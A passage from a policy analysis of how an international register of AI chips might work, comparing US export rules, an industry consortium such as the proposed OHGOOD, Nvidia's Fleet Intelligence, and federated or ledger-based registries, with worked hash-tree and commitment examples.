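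A second American measure, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, has been in force since 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not lawfully buy, and the rule aims to stop this. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives Chinese companies too much computing power. The rule treats companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo the same way.

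The limit is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power that American export rules use. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). A data-centre company can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked sites. If a later change in its customers pushes it over the limit, it needs a licence then, even for chips already installed. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule exempts computing power that customers use only for recommending products or content, as online shops do.

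Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who rents them, because the bureau considers smuggling more likely there. American companies and their subsidiaries qualify for an exception, but exporters who use it must file monthly reports (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). These reports could feed a register, but they would cover only some of the chips in five countries.

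Most of the other information would stay with companies. Exporters must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before making the sale. These records help investigators who already suspect a particular company, but they are much less useful to an official who wants to know how many chips are in Malaysia today.

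Malaysia may collect that figure itself. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Comparing the two could expose a data centre that had imported far more chips than it was running. It probably would not expose the loss of 300 chips out of 10,000, because ordinary changes in workload could easily hide a 3% fall in power use. The disclosures would amount to a national register if they were regular and included serial numbers, but not if they gave only import totals.

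Supplier states have also begun to cooperate through Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on technology supply chains. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration committing them to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA (2026). Japan and South Korea signed, but two of Belfield's five supplier states, Taiwan and the Netherlands, did not. Singapore signed in the same month that Commerce put it on the list of countries where diversion was likely.

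| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Agreed for the defence bill but not yet law | Audits, company statements or location checks, and a register if Commerce chooses to keep one |
| Commerce rule | In force | Licences, monthly reports and customer records at companies |
| Malaysia's disclosure duty | Announced | Data on chip imports and power use |
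| Pax Silica declaration | Signed | A promise to cooperate against smuggling |

None of the four measures requires anyone to keep an international register. They provide many of the legal powers needed for Belfield's first two phases, and the United States holds most of those powers. They do little for the third phase, because the June text of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a location device that would mean changing the hardware.

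### The 10,000 chips under American rules

Suppose the 10,000 chips are H100s, which together provide about 160 million TPP, and the cloud company is Malaysian-owned. The designer would need a licence before the chips could go to Malaysia. If the cloud company rented them to a Chinese developer, the developer would be using about 13 times the limit, which would require a licence wherever the data centre was. If the cloud company instead rented them to a French developer and later to a Brazilian one, it would probably not have to tell Commerce about the change.

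The 200 resold chips would need another licence even if they never left Malaysia. An American buyer would be exempt if the seller reported the sale. This requirement covers small resales better than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. However, the seller has to know the rules and follow them. A small Malaysian firm that had bought a few chips second-hand might never apply for a licence to resell them.

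The rule covers exports and transfers, so it would do little to verify whether the cloud company had scrapped 50 chips. The Chip Security Act could help if Commerce required audits or statements that accounted for every chip. Commerce would still have to decide what counted as proof of destruction.

The chance of finding the 300 missing chips would depend on the mechanism Commerce chose. A location check could show fairly soon that they had stopped responding, but a chip in a storeroom would not respond either. An auditor could inspect the site, but the cloud company might deceive the auditor. In one American case, prosecutors alleged that smugglers had set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines, the Washington Examiner reported. If the cloud company did the same, an auditor who counted boxes and read labels could conclude that all 10,000 chips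 were present.

Once Commerce knew about the loss, it could act without a vote from any international council. It could penalise the cloud company, refuse its next licence or put it on the trade blacklist. The threat of refusal would probably matter most, because a cloud company that can't buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors. The new rule also allows pressure on Malaysia itself, such as import restrictions, if its government tolerates evasion. American officials would still need permission to enter the storeroom, but they could make access a condition of the original sale.

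If the 300 chips vanished from a data centre in Texas instead, they would not be in the register. The June text does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States. This leaves out a large part of the world's stock, since the four biggest owners of AI computing power are all American companies. It also makes even smugglers harder to catch, because they can buy chips in the United States and send them abroad without declaring them. Belfield's registry would cover American data centres too, and China would have no reason to trust one that did not.

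### American rules that keep changing

Critics doubt that the United States would maintain a register for long enough. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Under one of its exceptions, exporters would have had to notify Commerce before sending a shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, equal to about 200 H100s, according to a summary on JD Supra. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, withdrew a planned replacement in March 2026 and formally repealed the original that November.

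Policy towards China also changed direction. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s, which are more powerful than H100s, to approved Chinese customers. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) capped sales of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Lau and colleagues report that by May Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China, and by December Congress was preparing a law restricting chip sales there.

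An interruption would harm a register more than it would harm most regulations. If a register stopped for 18 months while sales kept growing at their recent rate, about three-quarters of all the AI computing power sold up to that point would have been sold during the gap. The operator would then have to trace most of the world's stock through unrecorded resales.

Companies could also become reluctant to report if the export-control office changes how it interprets its rules. In November 2026 the office claimed that a rule from October 2023 had always restricted some rentals to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says this would surprise many companies, which had thought such rentals were legal. A Malaysian cloud company might reasonably hesitate to give detailed customer records to an office that could later decide that renting to those customers had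 always been illegal.

Supporters can reply that the details of US chip controls have changed more than their direction. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls since October 2022, despite "fits and starts". McGuire expects AI to become so important that letting chips go to most countries without any American oversight will soon "seem preposterous". The Chip Security Act would put tracking into law, and a new president could not repeal it alone.

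This reply works better for export controls than for a register. The Act would oblige Commerce to require some kind of security mechanism, but the record would be optional, so one commerce secretary could start it and the next could abandon it. An agreement among several supplier states would be sturdier, because Taiwan or Japan could go on collecting reports if the United States stopped. But they might not want to adopt every part of the plan. Convergence Analysis warned that making foreign companies report sales between themselves would mean drastically expanding American jurisdiction, and that allies would probably resist.

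### Chips designed in China

A register kept by Belfield's five supplier states would also miss chips that Chinese companies design and make in China, which is a supplier state but is not on his list. For now, the missing chips would be roughly 3% of sales, which is Huawei's share.

Supporters think that is small enough to accept. "The alternative to US AI chips is not Chinese AI chips," McGuire told Tom's Hardware. "It's no AI chips." Belfield thought China was years, perhaps decades, from making the most advanced chips without foreign suppliers. The suppliers also have some control over Chinese designs, because the best factories are outside China. Under the November rule, factories and packaging companies need a licence before handing over certain advanced chips made for designers that Washington has not cleared (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). A Chinese designer would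 therefore find it hard to use a Taiwanese factory without American officials knowing.

Whether 3% matters depends on the purpose of the register. An official checking whether American chips are reaching China illegally can ignore Huawei's chips. But an inspector verifying a treaty between the United States and China would need an accurate count of China's computing power, and the register would be least complete for China, where most of Huawei's chips probably are.

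The register could also widen the gap. A country that disliked the suppliers' terms would have a reason to buy from Huawei, and each sale would help Huawei make more and better chips. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce waive any of the tracking requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other powers could not deal with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Strong enough competition from Huawei could therefore lead the United States to stop tracking its own chips.

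## The case for an industry consortium or independent non-profit

Chip companies could keep a register even if the US government never required one, because they already hold much of the information. Most manufacturers give each AI chip a serial number, and the designer's sales records show who bought it. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. His government apparently lacked this information.

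A few companies could also start quickly. A database shared by just Nvidia and Google would cover most new supply, and the two companies could require registration in their sales contracts, which no parliament would have to ratify. Some of the tracking already exists. Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

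Foreign customers might object less to a company's system than to a government's. According to DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, companies have valid commercial reasons to check where chips are, but an American mandate would make customers doubt the security and privacy of American technology. A company's system would lose some of this advantage if the company passed its records to American officials.

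A vendor can track its own chips without anyone else's agreement, but it can't cover its competitors' chips, and it profits from the sales it records. Several vendors could instead form a consortium with a shared register and a seat for each vendor on the board. An independent non-profit could take reports from the same vendors but have its own board and funding, so that no vendor could delete an embarrassing entry or dismiss the director.

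### OHGOOD

The most detailed plan for a non-profit register is OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) The manufacturer would send OHGOOD each chip's identifier when it made the chip. Existing serial numbers would do at first. Later chips would ideally hold a secret key for signing messages, which would make their identifiers much harder to forge. Separate security chips that can do this cost less than a dollar, compared with around $40,000 for an AI chip, but the key would have to be inside the AI chip itself to be secure.

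Buyers would have to confirm each sale, partly because they can prove they have the chip by switching it on and having it sign a message, while a seller can't prove that it no longer has the chip. Ideally, OHGOOD would also ask the seller to confirm, which would catch mistakes and could make the seller liable for a false report. It would not require signed messages from resellers, because they would have to unpack and install every chip to produce them. A chain of dishonest resellers could therefore record false sales of a chip for some time before anyone had to prove who held it.

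OHGOOD would check a company's identity once, when the company opened an account, rather than at every sale. The company would also have to name its true owners, which matters because smugglers often hide behind shell companies. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that such companies were the largest of three routes by which restricted chips reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

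Some powerful chips go to people who play video games or edit films. OHGOOD would record that such a chip had gone to a low-risk owner, keep something like the shop's order number, and stop tracking the chip. Auditors would visit shops that sold many chips to such owners. If an AI company later bought the chip from a gamer, the company, not the gamer, would have to register it, because the company would know the rules better.

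A customer renting chips would authorise the cloud company to make entries on the customer's OHGOOD account. The company would report each rental within about seven days of its start and add the end date once it was known. It could leave out the customer's details for smaller rentals. In the Malaysian case, the foreign developer's name would appear in the register, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does not require. OHGOOD would publish its records by default, although the plan also sets out more restricted options.

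The plan suggests supplementing the non-profit's authority with a treaty, national regulators who could fine companies, and a threat to cut off chips to buyers with poor records. It also suggests a deposit scheme, which would need the agreement of only one stage of the supply chain.

### A deposit on every chip

Under this scheme, the company that produced a chip would pay a refundable deposit, and whoever owned the chip later would get the money back in instalments. In the plan's example, the deposit is 5% of the chip's price and is repaid over five years. For a $40,000 chip, that is $2,000, repaid at $400 a year. The 10,000 chips in the Malaysian case would tie up $20 million. The producer would probably add the deposit to the price, and the cloud company would collect $4 million a year as long as its registry entries were correct. If the cloud company could otherwise earn 8% on its money,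 the wait would cost it about $480 per chip, or 1.2% of the price.

The deposit would probably work well on owners who are merely careless. A small firm that buys 200 of the chips second-hand may never have heard of the register, but it could collect up to $80,000 a year by signing up. The operator could also use unclaimed instalments to identify which chips to look for.

It would do much less to stop a smuggler. Suppose a chip bought for $40,000 sells for $48,000 in China. The cloud company would gain $2.4 million by diverting 300 chips and lose at most $600,000 in deposits, or only $240,000 if it waited three years. The true mark-up is hard to know, and the 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese institutions had an average value of only about $30,000.

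A larger deposit would deter more people but would also cost honest buyers more. If the operator caught half of all diversions, a deposit would have to be at least $16,000, or 40% of the chip's price, to cancel a gain of $8,000. Deposits on the 10,000 chips would then tie up $160 million. A smuggler could also keep claiming instalments for chips that had left the country, unless the operator made owners prove each year that they still had the chips.

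Interest on the deposits could also pay for the register. At 4%, the $20 million would earn $800,000 in its first year. A non-profit with that income might not need donations from the companies whose reports it checks.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has the beginnings of a vendor's register. In December 2025 it presented what became Fleet Intelligence as optional software that data-centre operators could use to monitor their chips. By early November 2026 it required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. The next day its chief executive,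 Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that advanced Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

The customer installs a small program on each server, which reads data such as temperature, power use and errors but cannot change how the chips run. The program sends this data to an online service run by Nvidia, where the customer can see all its chips, grouped by site. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can check what it collects. The software can also estimate which country a chip is in from how long messages take to travel to and from Nvidia's servers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), which cites Reuters.

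Fleet Intelligence can also check that a chip is genuine. Each day, the chip signs a description of its state with a built-in certificate, and Nvidia's service compares this with the expected state. Nvidia offers the check for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. If the Malaysian chips were H100s, the dashboard would list them without this proof. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that engineers have demonstrated location checks based on signed replies from H100s, so the hardware may be able to support Nvidia's check.

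Nvidia describes the software as a way for *customers* to verify their chips' identity and location when the Commerce Department's export-control office audits them. It has not announced a continuous feed to the government. Tom's Hardware reported, before the wider requirement, that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the company had not said when the requirement would start or exactly how audits would check location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse.

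Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs worldwide at the end of November. Malaysia alone imported about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Fernholz cites in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*. The new requirement will presumably raise coverage, but it leaves out American cloud companies and foreign buyers that do not rent out chips.

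At the Malaysian data centre, the 300 missing chips, the 50 scrapped ones and the 200 resold ones would all stop reporting and disappear from the cloud company's dashboard. The resold chips would reappear only if their new owner installed the program. Nvidia could ask questions and visit, since it inspects customers' sites after delivery. It could also refuse to sell the cloud company any more chips, but it could not switch off the missing ones, because the software cannot disable them.

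### What the phone industry's register does

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, has much more experience of registering devices. Every mobile phone has a 15-digit identifier called an IMEI. Bodies approved by the GSMA give the manufacturer an eight-digit code for each phone model, and the manufacturer adds a six-digit serial number. The last digit is used to detect typing errors. The GSMA can therefore tell which model a number belongs to without knowing who owns the phone. A chip register could allocate numbers in the same way, but it would also need to record the owner's name.

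When a customer reports a stolen phone, the network operator can put its IMEI on a blocklist and share the entry through the GSMA's Device Registry. Other operators that use the list will refuse to connect the phone. Blocking works reasonably well inside a country where every operator takes part, so thieves export the phones. London's police told a parliamentary committee in 2025 that most phones stolen in the city went abroad, many to China and Hong Kong.

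Thieves can also change a phone's IMEI, which Britain made a crime in 2002. Manufacturers can assign duplicate IMEIs by mistake. In 2020, police in the Indian city of Meerut reported that more than 13,500 phones from one manufacturer shared an IMEI, so an operator that blocked one would have blocked them all.

A lock inside the phone seems to deter thieves better than a shared list. Apple added one to the iPhone in September 2013, and officials reported that iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York over the next year, though other causes may have contributed. The lock works in any country, whether or not local operators use the GSMA's list.

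AI chips have no equivalent lock today, and a blocklist would be even weaker for them than for phones. A stolen phone is of little use without a mobile network, but a stolen AI chip can run in a private data centre that doesn't check the register. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, the Illinois congressman, plans to close this gap with a bill requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before they could connect. The GSMA's record is therefore good evidence that an industry body can hand out identifiers, but not that it could stop chip smuggling.

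### Can the industry report on itself?

An industry register would sometimes contain facts that could reduce its members' sales. The dispute over whether tracking is feasible shows why outsiders might distrust such a register. The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Newsroom America reports that, by Foster's account, Nvidia's representatives privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this".

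Both statements could be honest. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) refers to "on-chip mechanisms", while the bill would also accept inspections and company statements. The association also represents many companies besides Nvidia. Its members earn 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, according to the Senate testimony of its vice-president, Isaacs (2025). Foster, a sponsor of the bill, is the only source for the private remark.

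In December 2025, three months before the association called the bill's mechanisms potentially infeasible, Nvidia confirmed to Wccftech that its software could indicate the country in which a chip was operating. Some tracking was therefore already feasible. The industry had a stronger argument about reliability, because software that works for a cooperative customer may fail against a smuggler, and some data centres have no internet connection.

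When MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company answered that diversion was insignificant, Infobae reports. American officials thought smugglers had already taken more than 115,000 restricted chips to China, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Fernholz cites an Epoch AI estimate of about two million for 2024 and 2025. These two estimates are too far apart for anyone to rely on either, but a register's operator should not have a financial reason to prefer the lowest estimate.

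The same problem affects inspections. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept visits, but it and the server maker Super Micro often leave these to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell more, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Singapore's Megaspeed by saying it had "counted every one" of its chips there. By then, American and Singaporean authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion, though the company denies wrongdoing. Even if Huang's count was right, counting chips does not reveal who rents them.

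Supporters of an industry register can answer that vendors should supply the data and someone else should check it. A non-profit could hire its own inspectors, keep vendors off its board and fund itself from the interest on deposits. It would still depend on vendors for data, and a vendor that disliked the non-profit's findings could stop reporting unless a contract or law required it to continue.

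### Competition law and companies that stay out

Chip designers compete for the same customers, so they can't freely show one another who bought what. In 1992 the European Commission banned an exchange of sales data among tractor makers in Britain. The exchange used vehicle registrations, collected through the makers' trade association, to show members each competitor's sales in small areas. The members had nearly 90% of the market, and the Commission thought that so much detail would weaken competition. The European courts upheld the ban. A chip consortium whose members could see every sale would reveal even more, and a few companies dominate that market too.

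An independent operator could reduce the risk by showing each vendor only its own entries and publishing totals after a delay. Vendors could still learn a good deal about their rivals from the totals. If Google subtracted its own sales from the five designers' combined computing power, more than four-fifths of the remainder would be Nvidia's. The operator might therefore have to publish broad ranges or leave out the breakdown by country.

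If the main vendors agreed not to supply a cloud company that had failed to register, the company could accuse them of an illegal boycott. To reduce this risk, each vendor could decide independently whether to supply the company, or a government could give the vendors legal protection. The US Defense Production Act, for example, gives companies a defence against competition lawsuits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. American officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A consortium that needed this protection would no longer be independent of government, although it would still not need a treaty.

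A consortium also has little power over companies that never signed an agreement. Nvidia can put conditions in its contract with the Malaysian cloud company, but the firm that buys the 200 resold chips has no contract with Nvidia. Mint's *Nvidia needs to think like a bank* observes that export controls can't show Nvidia every later buyer or cloud user. While Fleet Intelligence was still optional, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop much smuggling, because data-centre operators could decline to use it.

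Vendors could require each buyer to impose the same terms on the next buyer, and refuse software updates to unregistered chips. Governments could also make membership compulsory while leaving the industry to run the database, as the European Union does with the system that checks for fake medicines. Neither measure would do much to bring in Huawei. Huawei belongs to the GSMA, as do other Chinese phone makers and operators, but it needs valid IMEIs to sell phones that networks will accept. It can sell AI chips without anyone else's serial numbers, so a chip consortium would have to offer it some other reason to join.

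## The case for a distributed registry

Huawei might be more willing to register its chips if it did not have to send its records to American competitors. It would not have to under a distributed registry, because no single organisation would keep all the records. The term covers two designs. In a federated registry, each country keeps its own register and exchanges agreed information with the others in a common format. China would hold the details of Huawei's chips and might tell other countries only how many there were. In a permissioned ledger, approved parties such as governments or chip companies each hold an identical copy of a shared database. They can add entries but not delete them, and nobody can alter an entry alone, because the altered copy would no longer match the others.

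The best argument for a federated registry is that no state has to hand over its raw data. Each government would collect reports under its own law and could keep the names of companies and sites to itself. Countries could also build on existing or planned reporting rules, such as the disclosures that Malaysia plans to require from its data centres.

Supporters of a ledger worry more that one party might be dishonest or unreliable. A ledger has no single operator for a government to pressure or a company to bribe. If the United States withdrew, much as it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, the other members would still have the full history. If a hacker changed one copy, the others would expose the change. But a hacker who only wanted to read the records would have more copies to attack, so members would probably prefer to share coded records.

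A broader argument that many linked institutions should govern AI also supports both designs. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, call efforts to centralise AI governance premature. They compare a good system to the internet, where traffic takes another path if one fails. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives three reasons for a decentralised approach: different institutions can do different jobs, each can choose its own members, and work can begin without a treaty. It also warns of gaps, duplicated work and countries choosing whichever institution's rules they like best.

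These arguments are about AI governance as a whole, where it does little harm if two bodies study the same risk. Overlaps and gaps matter more in a chip registry. If two countries count the same chip, the world total is wrong, and if neither counts it, a smuggler may have it. The argument that a distributed system can start without a treaty applies best to a registry, because two national registries could begin exchanging data under an informal agreement.

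### The sale to Malaysia between national registries

Suppose Taiwan and Malaysia both belong to a federated registry. Taiwan's registry opens an entry for each of the 10,000 chips when the factory makes them. When the American designer ships them to the cloud company, Taiwan's registry sends Malaysia's registry a notice listing the chips' identifiers and the buyer. Malaysia's registry asks the cloud company to confirm that the chips have arrived, then sends back an acceptance. Taiwan closes its entries and Malaysia opens new ones only after that acceptance. Without this rule, both countries might count the chips while they were on the plane, or neither might.

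Malaysia would not have to tell Taiwan who later rented the chips. If the 200 resold chips stayed in Malaysia, it would not have to report that sale abroad either, unless the members had agreed to exchange such details.

Two registries can disagree even when both countries report honestly. Countries already report their trade in dangerous chemicals in a similar way, by sending annual totals to the OPCW, which compares them. *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) reports that three-quarters of the larger transfers declared for 2023 did not match. One cause is that some companies report the country named in the contract instead of the country the goods came from. With chips, Malaysia might record 10,000 from the United States, because the designer is American, while Taiwan records 10,000 sent to Malaysia. Officials with only the totals would see two large discrepancies,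 but if they had the serial numbers, they could quickly see that these were the same chips.

A factual dispute would be harder to settle. Suppose Taiwan's registry records 10,000 chips leaving and Malaysia's records 9,700 arriving. Neither registry can overrule the other. The members could agree in advance that unconfirmed chips stay on the sender's register, which would give the designer a reason to pursue the cloud company. But a dishonest buyer could then take all 10,000 chips, admit to receiving 9,700 and leave the designer responsible for the rest. The two governments would have to agree on someone to examine the shipping papers.

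### The same sale on a shared ledger

On a permissioned ledger, the factory adds an entry for each new chip, and the designer adds a digitally signed record of the sale. The members' computers check that the designer is the last recorded holder and has not already sold the same chips to someone else. The cloud company then adds a signed acceptance. Once enough members' computers have approved the entries, every copy of the ledger updates to match. Each new entry includes a code calculated from the chip's previous entry, so altering an old entry would break its link to the next one.

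If the cloud company accepts only 9,700 of the 10,000 chips, every member can see that 300 have no confirmed buyer. Members no longer have to reconcile two registers, but they still have two conflicting accounts, and the software can't determine which is true. If a company has made a mistake, it adds a correction and the original entry stays visible.

Corrections work this way in MATCH, a ledger prototype for chemical trade from the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The prototype alerts both companies when their reports of a sale differ, so they can fix the problem before it reaches their governments. Twelve national authorities and other organisations tested it, but with invented countries and companies. Vestergaard and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the software can catch honest errors, but much less about how governments would behave with real trade secrets at stake.

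A ledger could probably handle the volume of chip sales. Sandia, an American government laboratory, simulated 75,000 cylinders of uranium moving among 11 nuclear sites and found that its ledger could easily handle about 150,000 shipments a year. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs alone would produce more than 20 times as many entries, or about one every ten seconds. The company behind MATCH's ledger says its software can process hundreds of transactions a second.

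A shared ledger can show different members different records. SLAFKA, a prototype that Finland's nuclear regulator helped to build, lets a nuclear facility see only the material that it holds or is about to receive, according to the Stimson Center's *Launching SLAFKA*. The regulator can see every transaction. This arrangement suits a single country where every facility answers to the same regulator. In an international chip registry, the United States and China would need a way to check each other's entries without either country seeing every transaction.

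### Checking one chip without seeing the others

Cryptographers have a partial solution, which researchers first worked out in detail for nuclear weapons. The United States wanted North Korea to list all its nuclear sites, but North Korea feared the list would give the Americans targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposed that North Korea write the full list at the start, publish only a short code that fixed the list's contents, and reveal the sites one at a time as talks progressed.

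The code comes from a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters. In practice, nobody can work out the text from the string or find a second text that produces the same string. A string that ties someone to one version of a record without revealing it is called a cryptographic commitment.

Suppose Malaysia has only four chips. For each one, it writes an entry, adds a secret random number and puts both through the hash function to get a code. The codes here are invented, and real ones would be far longer.

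| Chip | Entry | Random number | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud company, Site A | 5821 | 7F |
| 2 | Cloud company, Site A | 1094 | 2C |
| 3 | Cloud company, Site A | 7736 | D9 |
| 4 | Small firm, Site B | 3350 | 40 |

The random numbers prevent guessing. Without them, a rival who knew the serial numbers could hash every plausible combination of chip, owner and site until one produced a matching code.

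Malaysia then combines the codes in pairs. It hashes 7F and 2C together to get B1, and D9 and 40 together to get E6. Then it hashes B1 and E6 together to get 93. This structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree. Malaysia publishes only the last code, which is called the root.

Later, an inspector asks about chip 3. Malaysia reveals that chip's entry and random number, along with code 40, which belongs to chip 4, and code B1, which covers chips 1 and 2. The inspector hashes the entry and random number to get D9, combines D9 with 40 to get E6, and combines B1 with E6 to get 93. This matches the published root, so the entry was in the register when Malaysia published the root. If Malaysia had since moved chip 3 to another site and rewritten the entry, the inspector would get a different root. The inspector learns nothing about where the other three chips are.

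The method stays practical for large numbers of chips. Each extra layer doubles the number of entries a tree can hold, so an inspector would need only 14 additional codes to check one of 10,000 chips, and 25 to check one of 20 million.

An ordinary hash tree can prove that an entry is present but not that one is missing. Philippe and colleagues dealt with this by giving every point on a grid of North Korea its own place in the tree. They expected only 100 to 200 sites among the grid's 151,200 points, so most places would contain a commitment to "nothing here". If American officials suspected a location, North Korea would have to reveal what it had recorded there. A chip registry could assign places by serial number. If an inspector found a chip in an unlisted warehouse, Malaysia would have to show what it had recorded for that chip, and a blank would prove that it had left the chip out.

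### Proving a national total

A state may also want to prove how many chips it has in total without revealing how many are at each site. It can do this with additive commitments, which hide each site's count but can be combined to check the total. The cryptographer Torben Pedersen published a suitable method in 1991. Ordinary hashes don't work for this, because adding the hashes of two counts doesn't give the hash of their sum.

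In the four-chip case, everyone agrees on three public numbers, 2, 3 and 23. To commit to the number of chips at a site, Malaysia raises 2 to the power of that number and 3 to the power of a secret random number. It multiplies the results, divides the product by 23 and publishes the remainder.

- Site A has three chips and the random number 4. 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4.
- Site B has one chip and the random number 5. 2¹ × 3⁵ = 486, which leaves a remainder of 3.

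Malaysia publishes the commitments 4 and 3 without naming the sites. It then announces that it has four chips in total and that its random numbers add up to 9. Anyone can check this by multiplying the two commitments, which gives 12, and calculating 2⁴ × 3⁹ = 314,928, which also leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. This works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The other governments can check that the total agrees with Malaysia's commitments, but they don't know whether the chips are split three and one or two and two.

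With numbers this small, Malaysia could easily find a false total that passed the check, so a real system would use numbers hundreds of digits long. Malaysia could also invent a site with minus 300 chips to cancel out 300 real ones. To prevent this, it would have to attach a zero-knowledge proof to each count, showing that the count was zero or more without revealing it. Malaysia might also add empty sites to its list to hide how many real ones it had.

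The same kind of proof could cover rules as well as totals. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system in which the United States and Russia would each keep a secret "passport" for each of their warheads. Whenever a warhead moved or went in for repair, its owner would send the other side a commitment to the new entry, with a proof that the change obeyed the treaty. At agreed intervals, each side could ask the other to open parts of earlier entries. Neither country trusts the other's hash function, so the system uses an American one and a Russian one together, and a country trying to cheat would have to break both. An American-Chinese chip registry could similarly combine an American hash function with China's own standard.

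Secrecy on this scale takes a lot of computing. In Perry's tests, producing the proof for one change took about 37 minutes on a rented server, although the other side could check it in a fraction of a second. If each new Google TPU needed a similar proof, about 230 such servers would have to run continuously. A large company could afford that, and Perry expects that a hash function better suited to these proofs would greatly reduce the work. A registry could also save work by proving facts about whole batches, since AI chips, unlike warheads, usually move in bulk.

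### What the chip proposals say about blockchains

A blockchain is a ledger that groups entries into blocks and uses hashes to link each block to the one before. Writers on AI chips sometimes recommend one but say little about how it would work. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ramiah and colleagues give one sentence to "blockchain-based chip serialization", which would number each chip and record its movements across borders on a shared ledger. They also suggest that factories might log each batch of silicon wafers on a blockchain. Ansari repeats the serialisation idea in one sentence.

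Neither paper explains who would hold copies of the ledger, how many of them would have to approve an entry, or who could correct a mistake. Ramiah and colleagues propose that SEMI, a chip industry trade association, help develop common data formats, but their plan would put the records in a centralised database with an international body in charge. If that body ran every copy of the blockchain, it could change them all at once, and the other parties would gain very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* has a simpler centralised design, in which chip owners would register with a central regulator.

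The nuclear and chemical prototypes are therefore better guides to a distributed chip registry than these chip proposals. But they cover far fewer objects, and a government usually already supervises the owners closely.

### Entries that were false from the start

Members can use a ledger to show that an entry has not changed, but not that it was true when somebody wrote it. Suppose the Malaysian cloud company sells the 300 missing chips to a smuggler and doesn't record the sale. Every copy of the ledger will still list the chips at the company's data centre. The copies will match and the hashes will be correct, but a proof of Malaysia's national total will include 300 chips that are no longer in the country.

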